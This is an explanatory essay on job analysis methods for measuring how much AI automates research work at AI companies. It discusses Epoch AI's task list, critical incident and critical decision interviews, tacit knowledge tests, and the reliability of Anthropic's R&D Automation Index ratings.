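In June 2026, three researchers at Epoch AI published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a first attempt at a detailed list of the tasks in AI research. They worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or benchmark results. A task list would show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't. They found O\*NET's own task statements far too broad for this purpose.

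The list has six categories that follow the research process: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each category has subcategories, which together contain over sixty tasks with descriptions and examples. The categories and subcategories also have inputs and outputs. For "run", the input could be a benchmark with its supporting software, and the output a set of final results. This category has three subcategories:

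- Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course.
- Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large computing clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover.
- Inference reliability engineering means keeping the systems that serve a model to its users stable and fast.

The researchers considered organising the list by stage of model development instead. They decided against it because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages, and others would not fit under any.

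They also rated how far current AI automates each task, using this scale:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: people do not use AI for it, or AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal: AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the way people work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human does most of the steering and reviews everything |
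| 3 | Collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges the limits of this work. The researchers compiled the list from published literature and brainstorming, and they call the ratings quite subjective. They expect that they missed some tasks and described others badly, and they want the categories to overlap less. Even a perfect list would not measure how well AI does each task or identify which tasks AI must take over before its own development speeds up sharply. AI might also advance by methods that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

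A job analyst would accept much of this. The tasks are specific enough to rate, and listing their inputs and outputs makes gaps easier to spot, because each input has to come from somewhere. The list also includes the work on computing clusters that research papers tend to leave out. But it lacks systematic evidence from job holders. Epoch AI describes no panels drawn from different kinds of teams, no confirmation that the list covers most of their work, and no survey of how many researchers do each task. The sixty tasks might cover 95 percent of the work, or only 60 percent, as the health technicians' list did.

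Epoch AI's list also doesn't match thresholds that refer to one job, because it describes the research process of a whole company. A junior researcher may never do half of the tasks on it. Before using the list for an entry-level threshold, an assessor would have to find out which of the tasks junior staff do.

The company could give the list to its first panel as a draft to correct. Six panels of six people, each meeting for two days, would take 72 working days of staff time, which is a modest amount for a company that employs hundreds of researchers.

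### How finely to divide the work

Once a list exists, the obvious thing to calculate is the share of its tasks that AI has automated. That figure depends heavily on how finely the analyst divided the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI does five of them:

| Version of the list | Tasks | Done by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| One of AI's tasks split into six | 15 | 10 | 67% |
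| One of the human tasks split into six | 15 | 5 | 33% |

All three rows describe the same situation. The problem affects published research too. Putka and colleagues describe a study by Handa and colleagues, which measured what fraction of each occupation's O\*NET tasks appeared in people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An occupation's result therefore depends partly on how finely O\*NET's analysts divided its work into tasks.

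Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. For instance, AI might watch a training run without help (a rating of 5) while a human still decides whether to stop it (a rating of 1). A single entry for "monitors training runs" might get a 3, which describes neither part and hides that someone still has to be on call.

The drawback is that the analyst has to predict how AI will develop to write a list that will later measure how it has developed. Two analysts with different predictions will divide the same job differently. Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely if they need "taste" (researchers' word for judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing), because people disagree about how soon AI will do them. This is sensible for studying the disagreement, but it can distort the overall percentage. Suppose AI does 30 of the 45 ordinary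 tasks on a list and none of the 5 that need taste, or 60 percent of the list. If the analyst divides each of those 5 into three, the figure drops to 50 percent.

No single level of detail is correct, so the analyst should choose a rule for how finely to divide tasks and apply it to the whole job before anyone rates them. It also helps to calculate AI's share of the subcategories as well as the tasks. If AI does 70 percent of the tasks but has completely taken over only 20 percent of the subcategories, the analyst should report both figures together. Weighting each task by the time it takes removes the effect in the table, because splitting a task into six pieces doesn't change the total time.

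Dividing tasks more finely has less effect on a threshold that requires AI to do the entire job, because it doesn't change whether some of the work is left for humans. With this threshold, too little detail is the greater risk, because a broad entry can hide the part that AI cannot do.

### Common errors in task lists

When people list their tasks, they leave out work that they find dull or do not think of as their real job. In the VA inventory, 35 percent of the tasks were administration, logistics or managing staff, which someone describing a clinic from memory could easily forget. Comparing the list with a diary exposes such gaps. If an engineer records 40 hours of work and only 31 of them match a listed task, the list covers 78 percent of that week, and the analyst can look for missing tasks in the other nine hours. A diary won't include the judgements that experts make without noticing,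 so the analyst needs a different kind of interview to uncover them.

Another error is to list what is easy to test. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* sorts O\*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of work and pairs these with the simpler tasks that are often substituted for them. Analysis, for example, means drawing a supported conclusion from evidence, but the common substitutes are finding information and summarising it. An analyst who starts from existing benchmarks may therefore list "summarises papers" and leave out "decides whether conflicting papers undermine the plan". A warning sign is that nearly every task on the list has a ready-made test with a known answer. The analyst can avoid this error by finishing the list before looking at any benchmarks, and then marking which tasks have a test. If only 25 of 60 tasks have one, the company needs more tests and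 should still keep all 60 on the list.

Managers, recruiters and outside experts tend to describe the work as they imagine it. When job holders read such a list, they find statements unclear or say that they don't do the tasks. Low ratings can also result from differences between positions with the same title. The health technicians had helped to write their own list, and Cronshaw and colleagues attributed their low ratings to the unusual variety of their positions. In that case the title covers two jobs, and the analyst may need a list for each.

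Job holders should decide what goes on the task list, with the analyst controlling how it is worded. Willis and colleagues also described the work separately from judging what technology could do. Clinic staff checked the tasks, and a different survey asked more than 156 experts in machine learning and robotics what current technology could automate. At an AI company, the same people may be experts on both the work and the technology, so they should agree on the task list before they discuss what AI can do.

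Finally, some tasks exist only because humans do the work. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share information in other ways. The O\*NET list in *Computer and Information Research Scientists* includes scheduling work and meeting managers and vendors to win their cooperation. Suppose 12 of 60 tasks are of this kind, and AI does none of them but does 45 of the other 48. AI then does 75 percent of the full list, but 94 percent of the tasks that an organisation of AI systems would need.

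The purpose given in a task statement helps the analyst identify tasks that AI systems might not need to do. For example, AI systems might not need a memo whose purpose is to let the next team continue the work. If the memo is meant to help the head of safety decide whether to continue, the company needs it for as long as a human makes that decision. The analyst should mark the possibly unnecessary tasks instead of deleting them, and calculate the result with and without them. A threshold based on whether AI could hold a junior researcher's position among human colleagues should include them, but one based on how fast AI could improve itself may not need to.

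AI also adds tasks to the job. Chan and colleagues expect that people may spend more of their time verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If the threshold refers to the job as it was on 1 January 2025, new tasks do not belong on the list, but they will appear in work diaries kept now. To reconstruct the older job, an analyst has to find out which of today's tasks people already did then, and which tasks they have since stopped doing.

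## Finding the tacit knowledge and judgement that a task list misses

A work diary can show that an engineer spent two hours watching a training run and then stopped it, but not what the engineer saw on the graph or why a less experienced colleague would have let the run continue. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it in their work but have not written it down and may be unable to state it. Psychologists try to uncover it with cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods that focus on the decisions experts make and the cues they respond to.

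Experts leave tacit knowledge and judgement out of a task list mainly because practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner follows a procedure step by step and can usually list the steps afterwards. After years of repetition, the steps blend together and the expert does most of them without conscious attention. Asking experts to be thorough helps little, because they can't report steps they don't notice taking.

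### How much experts leave out

Some of the clearest figures come from surgery. In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares what the experts taught with a full list of 46 steps, which drew on cognitive task analysis with three other surgeons.

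| Kind of step | On the full list | Omitted, on average | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained both what to do and how to do it for only 13 percent of the actions. When the researchers then interviewed them about the same operation, the experts described 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent with prompting. Even a skilled interview with one expert missed about a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several.

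This was a very small study of a single operation, and some of the "omissions" may be steps that only some surgeons take. But *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which experts in various fields often left out critical information about their judgements and decisions.

What researchers do say about their thinking may also be wrong. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied psychology researchers with different amounts of expertise as they designed simulated experiments, analysed the data and explained what they were doing. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent when the thinking was more abstract, such as when they were assessing a situation. An interviewer who asks "how do you decide which experiment to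 run?" may therefore get an account that doesn't match what the researcher does. It is safer to ask about one occasion and compare the answer with the logs and messages from that day.

### Copying a laser

Missing knowledge causes the most trouble when someone has to do the work from a written description. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case of this in physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to copy it. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

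Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from there. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to operate and gave up.

Secrecy explains part of this. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. However, even the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand which details mattered. Collins described one such detail in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The lead between a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, and the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only the circuit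 diagram, which didn't show how long the lead should be, put the capacitor on the bench. That made the lead too long, and the laser didn't work.

Experts also insisted on things that turned out not to matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this could not do it. A British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

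A description of a research job can go wrong in both of these ways. An AI system that works from it may fail because the description omits a detail like the short lead. An assessor who trusts the experts completely may also fail a system for using the equivalent of banister rail.

### Collecting critical incidents

The oldest method for getting round these problems is to ask people about specific events instead of asking them to describe their work in general. The psychologist John Flanagan developed it during the Second World War to find out what made pilots effective. For example, pilots had to recall a time in combat when they became disoriented, and describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) later set out the method for general use. A critical incident is an event that a person observed directly and that made a significant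 difference to the result.

Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, describes Flanagan's five steps. An AI company could apply them to a research job like this:

1. *State the aim of the work in everyday words.* "Run experiments whose results the team can rely on" is clear enough for people to recognise incidents that helped or harmed it. "Do excellent research" is not.
2. *Decide who will report and what they will report on.* Junior researchers can describe their own work, and supervisors can describe what they saw juniors do. Recent events are better, unless an older one was so important that people still remember it clearly.
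3. *Collect the incidents, usually by interview.* A suitable question is "Think of a time in the past three months when something you did saved an experiment or spoiled one. What happened?" If the details are full and precise, the analyst can take the report as accurate. A vague report may be partly wrong.
4. *Sort the incidents into categories.* This is the hardest step and relies on the analyst's judgement, so a second analyst should sort some of the same incidents to see whether similar categories emerge.
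5. *Report the categories, at a level of detail that suits their use.* To write test items, the company needs "checks whether two runs used the same data before comparing them", not "is careful".

As with a task list, the analyst stops collecting incidents when new ones add little, which Flanagan defines as only two or three new behaviours from another 100 incidents. If an AI company reaches that point at 300 incidents and each person supplies five, it needs 60 interviews. Some jobs need far more incidents, and Flanagan's upper figure was 4,000.

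### The critical decision method

A critical incident such as "stopped the run in time" shows which behaviour mattered, but not how the engineer knew what to do. The critical decision method examines a single event much more closely. Its developers first used it with officers in charge at fires, in a project for the US Army Research Institute, according to the page *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) describe it in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* as a variant of Flanagan's technique, with added questions about the cues people noticed, the distinctions they drew and how typical the situation seemed. They had also used it with paramedics, design engineers and computer programmers. Another study, *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, used it with programmers expert at debugging complex systems,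 which is close to what research engineers do.

The interviewer picks an unusual event, because routine ones rarely call for expertise, and goes through it several times with the person who handled it. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides forms for a shortened version. The expert describes a recent problem, the interviewer turns the account into a timeline, and they correct it together. They then go through the timeline step by step, with the interviewer asking what information the expert used and where it came from. In the full method, the interviewer usually ends by asking what could have gone differently, including what a novice would have done.

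Suppose a training run on 2,000 chips is scheduled to last 14 days. On the third evening an engineer stops it, although the error is falling faster than anyone expected and the rest of the team is pleased.

| Pass through the event | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|
| Story | The run looked too good, so the engineer stopped it. |
| Timeline | At 21:40 a machine failed. At 22:03 the run resumed automatically from a saved copy, and at 22:05 the error dropped. The engineer opened the graph at 22:10 and stopped the run at 22:25. |
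| Cues | The error fell in one step instead of a slope, just after the restart. The error on a separate set of text, which the model never trains on, had not moved. |
| Options | The engineer could let the run continue, wait until morning for a longer graph, or stop and inspect the data. The engineer suspected that the software feeding in the text had gone back to the beginning, so the model was seeing the same text again. |
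| What a novice would miss | A novice would check that the machines were working again and take the lower error as good news. |

A task list would contain about as much as the first answer. An assessor needs the cues, which appear only on the third pass.

The engineer didn't need to be sure there was repeated text before stopping the run to check. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a three-hour stop costs $12,000, and the remaining 11 days of the run cost about $1.06 million. If repeated text would ruin the rest of the run, checking is worthwhile even when the chance of repeated text is only slightly above 1 percent. The engineer may never have calculated this, but would know from experience that checking costs little compared with what could be lost by carrying on.

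One event reveals only the knowledge it required. Hoffman therefore also lists broader questions, such as whether the expert's judgement had ever conflicted with the data. Answers can be concrete. One weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of buildings in the city centre. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that such a rule would hardly be allowed into an official procedure.

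The engineer in the example knows the outcome, and may remember the early signs as clearer than they were. The interviewer should check the timeline against the system's logs and anything the engineer wrote that evening. It also helps to ask about times when a similar suspicion was wrong, because expert intuition will look better than it is if people describe only their successes.

### From the interview to a test item

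The assessor can now write a test item. The candidate gets the graph, the logs and the relevant code as they stood at 22:10, with a plain instruction to look after the run. The assessor should not ask "Is there a problem with the data?", because that gives away the cue. The candidate gets one point for connecting the drop with the restart, one for suggesting repeated text as a possible cause, and one for proposing a check that would settle the matter before the company spends much more on the run.

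The test also needs cases in which the right decision is to continue the run. For example, the same sudden drop might follow a planned change to easier text, recorded in the logs. With ten cases of each kind, a system that stops every run will get only half the decisions right.

Ordinary tasks require this kind of judgement too, as does the choice of what to research, which Epoch AI's list puts under "decide". In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) argues that every stage of a social science project includes some work that can be delegated to AI and some that can't. Zhang doesn't test this conceptual framework, but the stopped run fits it well. Watching the run is easy to delegate, but deciding that good news is suspicious may not be. The analyst should therefore note beside each task on the list the decisions and cues that the interviews uncovered.

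Items based on experts' best moments can easily demand more than the job does. If the threshold is the weakest acceptable junior researcher, the company should give the items to its junior staff too. It may find that half of them would have let the run continue, even though it considers their work good enough to keep them on.

### Tests of tacit knowledge

Psychologists have been combining items like these into tests since the 1980s. Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg's *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* (1985) included a test for academic psychologists. In one scenario, the test-taker is a second-year assistant professor who has published two unrelated articles and has no recognised research area. The test-taker rates how useful various next steps would be, such as improving their teaching or starting a long-term research project. In this and later work, psychologists' scores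 correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.5 with measures of success such as publications and citations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Wagner and Sternberg also found that scores correlated only weakly with a conventional test of verbal reasoning, and Sternberg later argued that practical intelligence is distinct from the general intelligence that IQ tests measure. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson criticised this claim in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), arguing that the evidence consisted of a few small studies of unusually able groups, such as Yale students. When everyone in a group scores highly on a reasoning test, the test's correlation with other measures tends to look weak. Sternberg replied that she had overlooked much of a broader research programme that used many methods and populations.

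The criticism of the small, selected samples seems right, but someone assessing AI doesn't need to settle what intelligence is. A more important problem for them is that much of the psychologists' test was about getting ahead at a university. People who know how to win tenure may well be cited more often, but an AI system doesn't need that knowledge. A test for a research job should focus on decisions about the research.

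Many employers use a similar format, the situational judgement test, which describes a problem at work and asks candidates to choose or rate possible responses. Michael McDaniel and colleagues (2007) combined 118 results covering almost 25,000 people and found an average correlation with job performance of 0.20, or 0.26 after allowing for errors in measuring performance. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in performance. That is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but far too weak to settle whether a particular system can do a job. Listing the responses also gives candidates hints. A system might pick "stop and inspect the data" from four options without having noticed a problem on its own, so open questions are better for testing AI.

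### Agreeing with experts and being right

The most common way to make an answer key for such a test is to ask experts to rate each response. Candidates then score better the closer their ratings are to the experts'. Suppose a panel gives "stop and inspect the data" an average rating of 6.5 out of 7 and "wait until morning" a rating of 2. A candidate who rates them 6 and 3 is a total of 1.5 points away from the panel, and one who rates them 3 and 6 is 7.5 points away. Another approach is to keep only the responses that experienced people and novices rate differently, and give credit for agreeing with the experienced people.

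Both approaches measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. If the laser builders who believed electrodes had to be precise had written an answer key, they would have marked the banister rail as a mistake. An AI system with better judgement than the expert panel will also lose points wherever the two differ.

Scoring against the outcome is better, if anyone can tell what the outcome was. Collins could tell when a TEA laser worked because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. When he moved on to early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell whether a detector worked, because the scientists themselves disagreed about it. AI research includes both situations. Researchers can tell whether a bug fix worked, but they may disagree for years about whether a line of work was worth pursuing.

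*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, scores research judgement against experimental results. Participants see two research ideas with the same goal and choose the one they think performed better in published experiments. On questions about language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, so their opinions would have been useless as an answer key. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained for the task and given a tool for finding papers chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time. However, comparing two finished ideas is a narrow part of research judgement, and the experts might do better on projects they know well.

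Results can also mislead when luck is involved. If the chance of repeated text is 5 percent, an engineer who stops 20 runs to check would find nothing wrong in about 19 of them, but all 20 decisions would still be correct at the prices above. For decisions like this, the key should use the costs and probabilities at the time, or average the results over many cases.

### Missing context or missing judgement

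An AI system may fail one of these items because it doesn't know something about the team or its code, or because it knows the facts and draws the wrong conclusion. The company can fix the first problem by supplying the missing facts, but the second is a limit of the system itself.

Human experts run into the first problem too. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group in Glasgow that was trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after being set ringing. No laboratory outside Moscow had managed it in about 20 years. The group spent three weeks on one crystal and tried 20 ways of suspending it. The Russian scientist who had supplied the crystal then checked his notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had told them, so better judgement about suspending crystals would not have helped. The group succeeded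 in 1999, after he had spent another week in Glasgow with a different crystal.

Collins divides the knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact into five kinds. In the table, the examples from AI research are invented.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from AI research | Can the company give it to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: people keep it back or have no room to publish it | A write-up leaves out four failed runs | Yes, by opening the records |
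| Mismatched salience: neither side knows what the other needs to be told | Nobody tells a new colleague that one cluster often restarts | Yes, once someone thinks to mention it |
| Ostensive: it has to be shown | What a healthy error graph looks like | Probably, with enough examples |
| Unrecognised: people do it without knowing that it matters | An engineer always restarts from an older saved copy, which happens to avoid a fault | Only if the logs contain it and someone, or the system, finds it |
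| Uncognised: people can do it but can't explain how | Sensing from a draft that its author doubts the result | Not in words |

The first two are missing context, and the last is close to what people usually mean by judgement. The middle two could be either missing context or judgement, so an assessor has to find out which by experiment.

A simple experiment is to test the system on the same 40 items under three conditions, starting afresh each time. In the first, it gets only the item. In the second, it also gets a short briefing with the relevant facts mixed with other facts. In the third, it gets no briefing but can search the team's full archive of messages, code and logs. Experienced researchers from another team take the test too, with different people in each condition. The scores below are invented.

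| Candidate | Item only | With briefing | With archive | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from another team | 19 | 34 | 30 | The briefing contains what a capable person needs |
| System A | 18 | 33 | 32 | It lacked context and can find it without help |
| System B | 18 | 33 | 20 | It can use the facts but doesn't find the ones that matter |
| System C | 18 | 20 | 19 | It lacks judgement |

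The briefing helped the outside researchers, so an important omission is a less likely explanation for why it didn't help System C. With 40 items, a difference of two or three could easily be chance, but a difference of 15 could not.

The briefing must contain facts and no advice. It can say "The data software went back to the beginning after a crash in March", but not "Be suspicious if the error drops after a restart", because that advice supplies the judgement that the item is meant to test.

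For a threshold like the imaginary company's, the system should have the tacit knowledge and judgement a new hire would have picked up by the second half of the first year, the period the specification uses. System A passes this part of the assessment if the weakest acceptable hire would score about 32. System B might also pass, but only if someone writes its briefings, and that person's time counts as supervision.

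### Anthropic's comparison of next steps

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a comparison of the judgement of Claude models and Anthropic's researchers on real work. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

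The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. With 129 cases, each percentage could be off by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64 percent covers only cases in which the researcher had chosen badly, so it does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic points this out, and also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If a quarter of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the judge would prefer the model in about 31 percent of them (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20). It would prefer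 the model more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of decisions were detours. This calculation is rough because most real decisions probably fall between the two groups, and nobody has tested those.

The second set also gives some evidence that the judge, itself a Claude, doesn't always favour other Claudes, since it didn't do so there. It could still have a milder bias. The judge also saw only the results of the researcher's choice, because nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour.

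The models had access only to the session, while the researcher may have known things from meetings or earlier projects, so some of the models' poor suggestions could reflect missing context. But the models also had a large advantage, because Anthropic chose the moments for them. In the training run example, the hardest part was noticing at 22:10 that there was a decision to make. A model doesn't have to notice this if the test stops the session at that point and prompts it for the next step.

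A stronger version would pick moments at random and have researchers judge the suggestions without knowing who made them. For a few dozen moments, the company could also use more computing power to carry out both suggestions and see which solved the problem sooner, rather than rely on the researchers' opinions.

None of this would test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, where Anthropic says large gaps between its models and people remain. How much this matters depends on which job the threshold refers to. Anthropic says its staff typically start by carrying out tasks someone else has specified, later receive goals and work out their own approach, and decide which problems are worth working on only at the most senior levels. A system could therefore have enough judgement for the entry-level job and still be poor at choosing problems.

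## Rating how far each task is automated

With a list of tasks and notes on the judgement they require, a company can rate how much of each task AI already does. Anthropic did this for its model development in 2026 and called the result the R&D Automation Index. It published the index on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that this came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

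### How Anthropic built its index

The work had five steps:

1. For each week of July 2026, Anthropic drew a random sample of 20 percent of the staff who work on model development.
2. A Claude agent went through Slack messages and other internal documents and extracted about 15,000 tasks that these people had worked on.
3. Anthropic arranged the tasks in a tree with 542 nodes and froze it. This made it a fixed basket, a task list that stays the same so that later ratings can be compared with earlier ones.
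4. One Claude agent gathered evidence about how staff did each kind of task and what part AI played.
5. Another Claude agent read the evidence and assigned an automation level from 0 to 5, on the scale that Epoch AI had proposed.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, 378 of the 542 nodes are task categories at the finest level. That is an average of about 40 original tasks per category.

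Anthropic sampled staff at random, which is a strength because volunteers might have been mostly people who are keen on AI. If the weekly draws were independent, about six in ten staff were picked at least once in four weeks. The sample could still miss tasks that come up only once or twice a year, and some of those matter a great deal, such as deciding the size of the next large training run.

The reliance on written records is more of a problem. Two researchers who settle the direction of a project over lunch leave no record for the agent to find, while a request to Claude to fix a script leaves a log. This would make the work look more automated than it is. But people may also hand Claude so many small jobs that they never mention them to a colleague, which would make the work look less automated. Work diaries from a few dozen of the sampled staff would help show which effect is larger.

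### What the ratings came to

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work (level 4), up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, so about 64 percent was at level 3 itself, where AI does large pieces and a human makes the decisions. None was fully autonomous (level 5). Since the task list dates from July, the February ratings must have been made retrospectively.

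AI may be close to automating some research jobs even though the share of tasks at level 5 is zero. A junior researcher doesn't work at level 5 either, because a supervisor sets, corrects and approves the work, which is close to the definition of level 4. The specification for the imaginary company allows AI as much supervision as a human junior gets, so a system could meet the threshold with every task at level 4. The share of tasks at level 4 is therefore the figure to watch, provided that supervising the AI takes no more time than supervising a junior would.

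A single percentage for the whole company also doesn't show how the AI-led tasks are spread across lines of research. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with humans making decisions throughout, or all ten tasks in 26 of the lines, which would then run with very little human direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises this problem and recommends that companies report levels for each task category and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

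People already base forecasts on these ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to conclude that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Such a forecast depends on the distinction between levels 3 and 4, so it matters how reliably people can tell them apart.

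### Agreement, and agreement by chance

Anthropic checked its ratings against those of its own staff:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model and staff, same level | 59% |
| Two members of staff, same level | 35% |
| Model and staff, within one level | 97% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by luck. If two people each call 95 percent of tasks level 3 without reading them, they will agree at least 90 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

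kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A negative value means less.

To find the chance agreement, one needs to know how often each rater uses each level. Suppose that both the model's and the staff's ratings follow the published shares, with 10 percent below level 3, 64 percent at level 3 and 26 percent at level 4. Two raters who assigned levels at random in these proportions would match 49 percent of the time:

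0.10² + 0.64² + 0.26² = 0.01 + 0.41 + 0.07 = 0.49

The observed 59 percent is 10 points above that, out of a possible 51, so kappa is about 0.2.

The 97 percent agreement within one level is also less impressive than it looks. If every rating below level 3 is a 2, random raters differ by more than one level only when one picks 2 and the other picks 4. That happens about 5 percent of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.26), so they would agree within one level about 95 percent of the time by chance. The same correction gives a kappa of about 0.4, but that depends on very few cases. If the observed agreement were 96 percent, kappa would drop to about 0.2.

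All this assumes that the rated items had the same mix of levels as the whole index, and the staff figure suggests that they did not. Raters who use the levels in the same proportions should match at least as often as chance predicts, unless they systematically disagree. Pairs of staff matched only 35 percent of the time, well below the 49 percent predicted by chance. Either the items they rated were more varied than the whole index, or staff spread their ratings more widely than the model did. Either would change the result. In this table, "wider" means an invented mix of 25 percent below level 3, 40 percent at level 3 and 35 percent at level 4.

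| Assumed mix of ratings | Chance agreement, model and staff | Kappa, model and staff | Kappa, pairs of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the published shares | 49% | 0.20 | −0.27 |
| Both are wider | 35% | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Only staff are wider | 37% | 0.35 | about 0 |

So the model's kappa could plausibly be nearer 0.4 than 0.2. The staff's kappa is low on any assumption. Their 35 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22 even if they had spread their ratings evenly over all six levels, which minimizes chance agreement.

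The two exact-match figures also look odd together. If each member of staff has a 59 percent chance of giving the model's rating, two of them will both give it about 35 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59). They should sometimes agree on a different rating too, so their total agreement should be above 35 percent. The comparisons may have used different tasks, or so few ratings that chance could have shifted the figures by several points. Knowing the number of items and raters would help to settle this.

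Kappa tends to be low when most items belong at one level, even if the raters are competent. When nearly everything is a 3, raters have few chances to show that they can recognise a 2 or a 4. The agreement figures are therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's judge is good, but a low kappa doesn't prove that it is bad.

### How wrong could the 26 percent be?

Errors partly cancel out in a total only if they go in both directions. If the judge mistook one in five level-3 tasks for level 4 and made no other mistakes, a reported 26 percent would mean a true share of 10 percent. If it instead mistook one in five level-4 tasks for level 3, the true share would be about 33 percent. Either pattern would be compatible with a judge that matches staff ratings 59 percent of the time and is almost always within one level.

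A cross-table would show which pattern is closer to the truth. For each task the model rated level 4, it lists how many staff rated that task 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it does the same for the other levels. If staff tend to choose 3 where the model chooses 4, the 26 percent is probably too high by their standard.

The increase since February is more reliable than the level in August, because a judge that always rates a little too high would have overrated February's logs too. But the dates could also have affected the ratings. If the judge associates later dates with more capable models, it may rate the same log 3 when it is dated February and 4 when it is dated August. Anthropic could test for this by removing dates and model names from a few hundred cases and having the agent rate them again.

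### What job analysts found about raters

Earlier job analyses also found low agreement between raters. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Erich Dierdorff and Mark Wilson pooled 299 estimates of reliability from 46 studies. After adjusting for the number of raters and the length of the scales, they found that ratings of specific tasks were more reliable than ratings of general work activities. Job holders gave less reliable ratings than trained analysts and technical experts did.

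Anthropic's staff agreed less with each other than with the model, which fits the result for job holders. But raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. One engineer may give all debugging to Claude while another, on a team with older code, does it by hand. If both rate "debugs training code" truthfully, their ratings will differ, and the category has no single correct level. Rating individual pieces of work instead of categories would separate this kind of disagreement from error.

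The finding is more encouraging for outside experts, who resemble the analysts and technical experts in those studies. It is less clear how it applies to an AI judge. An AI judge's repeated ratings of the same evidence can be extremely consistent, but they share any errors in how the model interprets that evidence, so running one model ten times is closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people.

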